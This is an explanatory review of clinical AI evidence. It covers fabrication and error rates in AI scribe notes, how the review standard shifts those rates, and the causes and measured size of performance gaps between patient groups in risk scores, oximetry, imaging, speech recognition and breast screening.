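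This is a rate for all serious documentation errors, including omissions, so the share of notes with a fabrication must be lower. Of the 618 findings, 29% were additions, 34% were wrong details and 23% were omissions. The rest were misplaced text or didn't fit the scheme. The six largest groups were:

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy |
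| Invented identity | 93 | 34 | An inaudible name became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave no diagnosis |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became 9 August 2026 |
| Examinations that never happened | 42 | 10 | A telephone history became examination findings |
| Plans recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG (heart tracing) that was still to be arranged appeared as performed that day |

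The aspirin allergy is probably the most dangerous of these examples. The patient had chest pain, and a doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment for a heart attack. The allergy and the invented names are clear cases of a model filling a gap with something plausible. Other mistakes look more like speech-recognition errors. One note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, when the clinician had prescribed Cetraben, a moisturising cream. Another halved the dose of paracetamol.

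A few errors came from speech that the scribe captured correctly. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately switched to a wrist brace, and two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. Fox and colleagues couldn't place this mistake in any published classification, because the clinician did say the words. They found it in only one consultation, so its frequency is unknown.

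Failures appeared in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of Scribe B's and 42.3% of Scribe C's. The researchers decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A received a transcript instead of audio and so couldn't make transcription errors. All 53 missing diagnoses came from Scribe A, which suggests a problem with its note format. Notes from the scenarios with planted traps failed less often (18.3%) than notes from the recorded UK consultations (43.4%), so the traps didn't inflate the overall rate.

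The test conditions made some errors more likely. In a hospital, a scribe may receive the patient's name, sex and the date of the visit from the record system, but these products had only the consultation and whatever their own apps supplied. Excluding all invented identities and all relative dates that the products turned into calendar dates lowers the overall rate to 24.8%. All the consultations were also in English, and real ones tend to be longer and messier. The rate in live use could be higher or lower.

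The researchers used models both to find errors and to judge them, so they asked clinicians to check samples. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The two clinicians also saw 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, without knowing which ones these were, and considered all of them genuine. The panel may be too strict, in which case the real error rate is higher, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They work for Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, but they used none of its products in this study and published their prompts and findings.

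### The same notes under different standards

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their strict rule had affected their result. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 suspected errors among them. They changed only the instruction, which now told the model to keep any suspected error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
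|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models plus tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient towards the suspicion | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Two hospitals could therefore review the same notes and report error rates of 28% and 97%, and each could be right by its own standard. The lenient review kept every error the panel upheld and added 889 more, many minor or arguable. Changing the model had less effect than changing the instruction, but GPT-5.5 still flagged twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict wording. The second model and the tiebreak together changed the share of upheld errors by only one percentage point.

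The standard can also change which product looks better. The share of suspected errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A hospital comparing two scribes should at least use the same reviewer and instruction for both, and be wary of a ranking that holds under only one standard.

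The review standard affects the counts of some kinds of error more than others. In the full audit, the strict panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and values and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note, so a reviewer told to reject doubtful cases will reject most suspected omissions.

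This helps explain why scribe studies disagree about how common omissions are relative to other errors. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in three earlier studies with human reviewers, including the one by Biro and colleagues, but only 23% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. Whether a hospital worries more about missing facts or false statements could therefore depend on which studies it reads. The results are close when omissions are counted per note. Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of notes at UC Davis, compared with 15.4% in the audit. This similarity may be a coincidence, because the two reviews used such different methods.

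Human reviewers are also an inconsistent standard. Fox and colleagues cite two 2026 preprints by Bergman and colleagues. The first was written entirely by employees of the vendor whose product it tested. In it, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. In the second, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement score was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

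A low rate from human reviewers may therefore mean that the notes are good or that the reviewers missed errors. In the Augnito study, human annotators also flagged far less than the automated reviewer did under its literal rule, but about as much as it did under its looser rule. These studies suggest that a percentage means little without the rule used to produce it, whether people or software applied that rule.

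### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

A scribe's fabrication rate is of little use in deciding whether a hospital should adopt it without a rate for the notes it would replace. The most direct comparison comes from a scribe vendor. Palm and colleagues (2025), whose study Fox and colleagues describe, compared AI-written and physician-written notes for the same visits. Reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucination and said yes for 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

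The scribe's rate was 11 percentage points higher than the physicians', but a fifth of physicians probably didn't invent things about their patients. A physician who presses on an abdomen without saying anything can truthfully write "soft", but a reviewer who has only the conversation will see no support for it. A scribe has no access to that silent examination, so it would have no basis for writing the same word. Equal rates on this measure could therefore hide a real difference in how many statements are false.

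The same problem affects *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024). Two medical experts found 286 unsupported items in 100 summaries that doctors wrote for patients, and 114 in 100 that language models wrote. The experts checked both sets against only the section of the hospital record that describes the patient's stay. The models had only that section, but the doctors had met their patients and could read the rest of the file, so some of the doctors' unsupported items may be true. The experts also agreed on only about half of the items they marked, and the AI summaries covered 20 patients.

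Asgari and colleagues avoided much of this by having clinicians write notes from the same transcripts the model received. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. This is a fairer test of writing from a transcript, but doctors don't normally work that way, and the comparison covered only 25 consultations. In an earlier study that the paper cites, human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions, while notes by BART, an older language model, averaged 3.9 and 6.6.

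The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former US military personnel, carried out a broader comparison. Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave five standardised primary care cases to 11 scribe products and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to Fox and colleagues, the AI notes scored lower than the human ones on every part of the scale. Because the comparison covered 11 products, the result is harder to attribute to one weak vendor.

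That result is about overall quality, though, not the number of fabrications. The scale was a version of the PDQI-9, a nine-item questionnaire about medical notes, and its scores can depend heavily on the rater. In a 2017 study, two raters scored the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.07, or almost no relationship. Thirty raters should average out some of that noise. A study at NYU Langone, *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, also found more fabrications in AI drafts than in those written by physicians.

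The evidence leans slightly towards AI notes containing more fabrications than clinicians' notes, but the results differ by task and by what the reviewer could see. Reviewers would need a video recording or an observer in the room to distinguish an examination that was done but not described aloud from an invented one. The comparison should also include the notes that clinicians sign after editing an AI draft, because those replace the old notes.

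### The main results side by side

In the table below, "fabrication" follows each study's own definition. The percentages refer to different units and mostly can't be compared directly.

| Source | Tool and date | Unit | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Scribe in use at UC Davis, July–August 2024 | Note | The treating physician | 11.5% had a fabrication |
| Yesil Science | Epic's summariser in use at Mount Sinai, 2026 preprint | Statement | Automated detector | 11.79% flagged |
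| Healthcare Purchasing News | Hospital-course tool in use at Stanford, 2026 | Summary | Physicians using the tool | Fabrications rare |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 on mock consultations, 2025 | Sentence | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | 1.47% unsupported |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | GPT-4 on past emergency visits, 2025 | Summary | Study reviewers | 42% had a fabrication |
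| Palm and colleagues | A vendor's scribe, 2025 | Note | Raters answering one yes-or-no question | 31% of AI notes, 20% of physicians' notes |
| *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* | Language models and doctors, 2024 | Unsupported item | Two medical experts | 114 per 100 AI summaries, 286 per 100 doctors' summaries |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes on test consultations, June and August 2026 | Note | Panel of AI models | 31.3% had a failure of any kind |

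Only the first three rows describe tools used with real patients. One of those relies on physicians' memories, another on a detector that physicians tested on five summaries, and the third gives no percentage. The UC Davis figure is the most relevant to a hospital choosing a scribe today, but it describes software from 2024 and is probably an undercount. The audit is more recent and thorough, and it suggests that current products could plausibly make serious errors of some kind in a fifth to two-fifths of drafts.

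### What happens after the clinician signs

Almost all of these rates describe drafts. Deleting a fabrication takes the clinician some time, but one that stays in the signed note can affect later care, and few studies have measured how many stay. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 drafts with editing data unedited, and 11.5% of the rated drafts had a fabrication. If fabrications were as common in unedited drafts as in the rated ones, about 1.7% of all notes would have entered the record unedited with a fabrication. The actual share is probably lower, because physicians presumably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones. This estimate also leaves out fabrications that physicians miss in drafts they do edit, even heavily.

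*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a small trial in a children's emergency department that followed errors through to the final document. An open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted 58 discharge documents, and clinicians edited 48 of them before signing. The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions in the drafts but corrected only six of the 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations.

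Twenty errors reached the final documents, about one for every three patients. The kind of error probably matters as much as the total. An extra claim about a child's illness stands out to the doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation replaces something that was in the record, so the sentence still looks familiar. A doctor would likely notice if "MS" in a medication list became "multiple sclerosis" instead of "morphine sulfate", but many abbreviations have two meanings that both fit the patient.

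The researchers judged that none of the final records contained a seriously consequential discrepancy. But only 58 records were AI-assisted, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. The trial didn't follow the children's longer-term health.

Evidence of actual harm is weaker still. The severity scores at UC Davis, the safety ratings at Stanford and the harm scores for the emergency summaries are all opinions about what an error could do. None of these studies traced a fabricated statement from a signed note to a later decision, such as a withheld drug or a repeated test, and then to the patient's outcome. To do that, researchers would have to keep the original recording or record extract, compare it with the signed note, and follow patients whose notes contained errors alongside similar patients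 whose notes did not. Physicians at UC Davis rated 2.5% of drafts as containing a fabrication that could cause serious harm, so a study there would need thousands of notes, even before allowing for the errors that physicians catch.

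## Why does clinical AI perform worse for some groups of patients?

Both the share of UC Davis notes with a reported fabrication (11.5%) and a risk score's accuracy are averages over many patients, and some groups get much worse results than these averages suggest. The right fix depends on the cause, since extra training data won't correct a sensor that misreads dark skin, and a better sensor won't help if the model predicts the wrong outcome.

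### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, the systems use software to choose candidates. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and prediction target of one widely used commercial algorithm, which outsiders rarely see. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

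The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not patients' race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The scores were fair as predictions of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and diabetes at the same score. The health system spent about $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions, so an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will rank the Black patient lower.

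The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information not available to any algorithm in advance. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained new models on the same data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group identified by the second model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, a fairly modest loss for a hospital that also wants to control spending.

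Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of this bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection within each score band, a difference that could be due to chance. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Changing the target to a mix of health and cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. Recorded conditions are also an imperfect target, because people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

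### A sensor that reads too high

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high on darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of measurements from White patients. The study grouped patients by recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour.

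Hospital software takes these oxygen readings as inputs, and even a small error can matter. The National Early Warning Score, a points system that British hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients, gives three points for an oxygen level of 91% and one point for 94%. If a patient's true level is 91% but the device shows 94%, a total that should be five, enough for an urgent review, comes out as three. A machine-learning model that uses the same reading can make the same mistake, but it has no visible points table that would help explain the error.

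Oximeter error does more damage if it also affects the reference label. Suppose a hospital defines respiratory deterioration as an oximeter reading below 90% and uses that definition to train and check a model. A patient with a true level of 87% and a reading of 92% is then labeled as not deteriorating. If the model predicts low risk, that prediction is scored as correct, and a comparison of sensitivity by race can show no gap. Only blood tests or later outcomes, such as a transfer to intensive care, would reveal the miss. Even those are incomplete, because doctors are less likely to order a blood test for someone whose oximeter reading looks normal.

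### Too few examples

Training usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and a small group has little effect on that average. Suppose 5% of the training patients belong to one group. A change that raises that group's error rate by ten percentage points and lowers everyone else's by one point still reduces the overall error rate by 0.45 points, so training will tend to produce it. The training data also contain fewer examples of how a disease looks in that group.

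In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained the same kinds of chest X-ray model on datasets with different proportions of men and women, then tested each model on both sexes. Performance fell for whichever sex was underrepresented in training. Because the researchers changed the proportions themselves, this is better evidence of cause than the usual finding that a tool does worse on a group that is also rare in its training data.

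Test data can have the same omissions, which makes the performance gap harder to see. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 collections of conversations between patients and clinicians. Only one contained recordings of real clinic visits. It held 162 conversations in English, Hindi and Kannada, and it isn't public. Most of the others were simulated or came from online medical forums. Consultations in India often last about two minutes, with relatives answering for the patient and people switching language mid-sentence. A vendor that tests on two-person conversations in English learns little about how its scribe handles these conditions.

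Adding more data has limits as a remedy. Including more Black patients in the cost algorithm's training data would only have made it better at predicting the health system's low spending on them.

### Shortcuts in scans

An imaging model will use anything in the picture that helps predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. If doctors recorded a finding more often in one group, visible signs of group membership help the model predict that finding. Two patients from different groups can then get different scores for the same shadow on the lung.

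Gichoya and colleagues showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that medical images contain clues to a patient's race. They trained models to identify self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists can't do reliably. On chest X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences in body size and disease didn't explain the result, and the models still did well on images filtered so heavily that a person could barely recognise them as X-rays. However, a diagnostic model might contain information about race without using it.

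*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) found that diagnostic models whose internal features revealed more about patients' demographics tended to have larger subgroup gaps, which suggests that at least some models use this information as a shortcut. Training methods that suppress it narrowed the gaps on new patients from the same source with little loss of overall accuracy, but the improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. A model with the smallest gap at its original site could have a larger one elsewhere, probably because the link between demographics and disease labels differs from place to place. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better across sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original site. Removing the shortcut is therefore worth trying, but a hospital that buys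 a "debiased" model still has to measure the gap on its own patients.

### When a disease is more common in one group

Disease rates alone can produce a gap, even with perfect sensors and plenty of data. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and then used at one where 20% do. It may underestimate risk at the second hospital. If septic patients look alike at both hospitals, and so do the others, the odds of sepsis for a given patient should be 2.25 times as high at the second:

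(0.20 / 0.80) ÷ (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25

At a hospital where a disease is more common than in the model's training data, a patient with a 30% score can have a true risk of about 49%. The model can also underestimate risk within a single hospital if the disease is twice as common in one group and none of the model's inputs reflect that difference.

Recalibrating the model for each group fixes the predicted risks, but error rates can still differ between groups. For example, a hypothetical model could give every patient a risk score of either 50% or 10%, with both scores exactly right in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. The hospital flags everyone with a 50% score.

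| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with a 50% score (flagged) | 400 | 200 |
| Patients with a 10% score (not flagged) | 600 | 800 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 260 | 180 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 200 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 56% |

In both groups, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of deteriorating. But patients in group A who stay well are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in group B, and group B patients who deteriorate are nearly twice as likely to get no alarm. Each group could reasonably complain that the tool treats it worse.

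The conflict follows from the definitions. With *p* as the share of a group that has the outcome and PPV as positive predictive value:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If a tool has the same PPV in two groups with different disease rates (*p*), its false positive rate and sensitivity can't both match across the groups unless it makes no false alarms or detects no cases. Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result in 2016, which Mukundan and colleagues restate: calibration conflicts with equal average scores. That conflict disappears only if the groups have equal disease rates or the predictions are perfect.

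The hospital could instead lower the alarm threshold for group B. To reach 77% sensitivity in that group with this crude score, it would also have to flag about 385 of the patients with a 10% score. Alarms in group B would nearly triple, from 200 to 585, and fewer than a quarter would be correct. A score with finer steps would reach the target with fewer false alarms, but the hospital would still have to flag people at lower risk.

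The choice of measure should therefore depend on what happens after a flag. Sensitivity matters most when the main danger is missing a patient, but if the score decides who gets a limited place, it matters more that equal scores mean equal need. Obermeyer and colleagues chose that kind of calibration for this reason, but their result also shows its weakness, because the algorithm passed when they checked it against cost but failed against health.

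The theorem is also easy to misuse as an excuse for gaps with other causes, such as a sensitivity gap caused by oximeter errors. It only rules out equality on every measure at once. And if doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, part of the difference in recorded rates is an error.

### Speech that recognisers get wrong

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that an accent can leave a speech recogniser with several plausible wordings. Impaired speech can do the same. The recogniser then relies more on patterns in its training data, which come mostly from people without that accent or impairment.

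Speech recognition errors are usually measured by word error rate, the number of substituted, inserted and missing words divided by the number actually spoken. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues in which the rate was twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial speech recognition services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and 216 people without it. All six had higher error rates for speakers with aphasia, and the best had a rate of 12% for them and 6% for the others. Averaged over the services, the rate was 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for those who struggle to get words out. The average rate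 was also about five percentage points higher for African American speakers than for White speakers after adjustment for aphasia, education, pauses and noise.

Word error rate does not distinguish garbled words from invented ones. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) looked specifically for invented text from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short clips from a similar set of interviews through it twice. Invented passages usually changed between runs, so the researchers looked for differences between the two transcripts and checked them by hand. This method misses any invention that was the same in both runs.

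About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. Of those, 38% included something potentially harmful, such as violence or a made-up health problem. In one example that Mei and colleagues quote, a speaker mentioned a viral illness and Whisper added a sentence about taking "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses seem to explain part of this gap. 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. According to the researchers' regression, that difference alone would raise the odds of invented text by about 28%.

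Those figures are now out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 affected clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced fabricated text. Speech recognisers from five other companies produced none on the same clips. But the researchers had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison couldn't show where the other products fail. Mei and colleagues published their study later, but its transcripts date from October 2023, before the update. Those transcripts contained 56 fabrications, all from Whisper and 53 of them for speakers with aphasia.

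Later tests have mostly used audio with no speech in it, so any text produced is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of such clips. On another test set, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version. They reduced it to 27.3% by shifting the model's internal activity away from patterns that accompany invented text. Whisper evidently still invented text after the 2023 update, although these tests differ from consultations, which rarely contain only noise.

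A modified speech recogniser gives more direct evidence that developers can fix the problem for patients. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) produced no harmful fabrications on the aphasia recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, which its developers fixed by deleting words that lasted less than a twentieth of a second. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full aphasia test on the recognisers that scribes use in 2026.

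### When the subgroup gap is a fabrication gap

An ambient scribe that recognizes some patients' speech poorly can fabricate more in those patients' notes. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) cites a study that found an average of 13.9 transcript errors per note, of which 19.5%, or about 2.7, reached the note. If the scribe made twice as many transcript errors for a patient and the same share reached the note, the note would contain about 5.4 errors.

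The share may not stay the same, because the language model that writes the note can correct some errors from context. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Whisper made significantly more errors when non-native speakers read clinical text, and a correction pass by GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. This may explain why Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, found no significant effect of accent on total errors in simulated consultations. Among speech impairments, recognition was nearly perfect for cleft palate speech but much worse for phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly replaces one sound with another. That can turn a word into a different real word, which is harder for a language model to recognize as an error.

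Correcting a transcript from context is also risky, because it means choosing the most likely words. If a patient with slurred speech names an unusual drug, the most likely correction may be a common drug. The note will then read more smoothly than the transcript but still name the wrong drug.

Interpreted visits offer an especially clear example of fabrication. In one scene that Rabotin and colleagues scripted, the clinician asked in English about black stools or bright red blood. The interpreter passed on only the question about red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes wrote that the patient had denied black stools, a possible sign of stomach bleeding, though nobody had asked about them in Spanish. An English-speaking patient would have heard the whole question. The interpreter made the original mistake. The study also had no comparison visits without an interpreter, so it can't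 show how much more often this happens to Spanish speakers.

Ambient AI can also mix up speakers when relatives or interpreters are in the room. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts with this error, including one that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Patients who bring someone to speak for them are often older, disabled or less fluent in the clinician's language, so this error probably affects those groups more.

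Few studies have directly measured fabrication by patient group. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published scribe evaluations have used mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. When Ontario chose scribes for its health services, evaluators found fabricated content from 9 of the 20 approved vendors, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Every vendor worked from the same two simulated recordings, and the province did not ask for bias test results, so those tests can't show which patients would get more fabrications.

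### Demographic details in a language model's prompt

A language model predicts each word from everything in its input, including a patient's age, sex or race. These details are sometimes medically relevant. For example, abdominal pain should raise the possibility of pregnancy in a woman of 25 but not in a man of 70. But the training text also reflects how clinicians have treated different groups. Obermeyer and colleagues mention research showing that physicians perceive Black patients' pain tolerance differently, and *Beyond Time Saved* cites studies in which clinicians' notes used stigmatising terms more often for minority patients. If the training text links Black patients with weaker pain relief, the word "Black" in a prompt can make the model more likely to suggest weaker pain relief, because next-word prediction does not distinguish clinicians' habits from real biological differences.

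A surname, a dialect, a postcode or the phrase "lives in a shelter" can carry associations similar to those of naming the patient's group. Deleting the race field leaves much of this information in place, just as leaving race out of the cost algorithm didn't stop it from ranking Black patients too low. Deleting the field can also remove information the model needs, such as ancestry when sickle cell disease is possible.

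Suppose two people send a clinic the same message about chest pain, but one adds that she has no insurance. A model drafting the replies might tell her to book a low-cost appointment and the other person to go to an emergency department, because people often discuss insurance and cheaper care together. Each reply could look sensible to the nurse who checks it, because she sees only one at a time.

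## How large are the gaps in tools that are in use?

Most published evaluations of marketed radiology AI don't give results by patient group. Several recent evaluations that compared groups found no clear gap by race, age or sex, though many of the groups were too small to rule out a large gap. The evidence is strongest for breast screening and much weaker for risk scores and ambient scribes.

### How often anyone publishes results by group

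Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 validation studies, published up to November 2024, of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies (14%) reported both the number of patients in each demographic group and the product's performance for that group. Eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include these results, and manufacturer funding made no significant difference either.

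A good overall result leaves a lot of room for a gap. Across 27 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product, the average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If every patient whose disease the software missed was a woman, and women also made up 47% of those with disease, its sensitivity for women would be:

1 − (1 − 0.84)/0.47 = 66%

For men it would be 100%. An overall sensitivity of 84% is possible even if the tool misses every case in a group that makes up 14% of patients. A gap that extreme is unlikely, but the overall figure can't rule it out. Lunit's product is better documented than most, since 16 of the 34 studies that evaluated it reported results for at least one kind of group.

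The summaries that the FDA publishes for authorised devices are no more informative. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 of them from 2021 to 2025 and found evidence about fairness in 130, or about 12%. The paper reports 25% because it excludes 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence of any kind. Among the remaining 519, the share rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025. Most of this evidence was performance by subgroup, but the paper also counted steps to reduce bias, so the share with results by subgroup may be lower.

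Other reviews give different percentages, partly because they count different things. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 43.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave the sex of the people tested, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. Those figures don't measure how well the devices worked for each group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found an assessment of bias in 8.7%. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, describes a review by Siontis and colleagues in which 28.7% of the clinical performance studies had information on sex subgroups.

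In Japan, none of the 20 approved radiology products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* had published results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had results by scanner manufacturer, so breaking results down is evidently possible. One of the three, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon ones. Manufacturers may have done the missing analyses, since regulators may receive more than they publish, but a hospital choosing a product can only use what is public.

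### Breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (March 2026) compared an AI system with the first human reader of each mammogram and found no notable differences by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. However, in two groups the AI failed a test of whether its sensitivity was at most five percentage points worse than the human's. In the mixed-ethnicity group, a sample of 1,132, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower (95% confidence interval 16.0 lower to no difference). In the most deprived tenth of areas, a sample of 2,192, it was 7.0 points higher, but the AI still failed the test because so few of the women had cancer that the interval ran from 10.3 points lower to 24.4 higher.

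*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, also from March 2026, has the same problem, even though it covered 45,602 women. The researchers again saw no notable differences, but 25 of their 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. For women whose ethnicity was not specified, sensitivity was 6.0 points lower with AI than with human readers alone (interval 12.7 lower to 0.6 higher). *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, an American study of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, included only 202 patients, all of whom went on to have a biopsy. The researchers found no significant difference by age, race and ethnicity, or breast density, but so small a sample is weak evidence that there is none.

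Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, used a far larger dataset of 306,839 screening cases from three UK centres between 2017 and 2021. Two people normally read each mammogram in UK screening. The researchers simulated replacing the second reader with a commercial AI system from DeepHealth whenever the AI agreed with the first reader. When the two disagreed, a second person read the case as usual.

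The table shows cancers detected per 1,000 cases, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Cases | Two human readers | AI as second reader | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 60 | 163,026 | 6.2 (5.8–6.6) | 6.1 (5.7–6.5) | −0.08 |
| 60 and over | 143,813 | 10.2 (9.7–10.7) | 10.0 (9.5–10.6) | −0.16 |
| Less dense breasts | 178,312 | 7.6 (7.2–8.0) | 7.5 (7.1–7.9) | −0.13 |
| Denser breasts | 128,175 | 8.9 (8.4–9.4) | 8.8 (8.3–9.3) | −0.10 |
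| White | 92,644 | 9.9 (9.3–10.5) | 9.6 (9.0–10.3) | −0.24 |
| Non-White | 65,060 | 8.0 (7.4–8.7) | 7.9 (7.3–8.6) | −0.12 |

The AI set-up passed the researchers' test in every group, as they could rule out a relative drop of more than 5% in cancer detection. The largest drop was among White women, with about 22 fewer cancers detected in 92,644 cases, compared with about eight fewer in 65,060 among non-White women. Detection rates already differed between these two groups with human readers, which may partly reflect how common breast cancer is in each.

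This is the best evidence here that a marketed imaging tool can work about equally well across groups, but the ethnicity data came from only one centre. The researchers also put 19,273 Black and 33,505 Asian cases in the same non-White group, so a gap that affected only Black women could disappear in the average. Several of the researchers worked for the vendor.

The result also reflects the AI and human readers working together. If the AI misses a cancer that the first reader spots, the disagreement sends the case to a second person, so a weak AI would do limited damage. The AI's own performance varied more across subgroups. It flagged 41.2% of the cancers that women developed between screening rounds overall, with subgroup rates from 33.3% to 46.8%. There were only 377 of these cancers, so chance could explain much of the spread.

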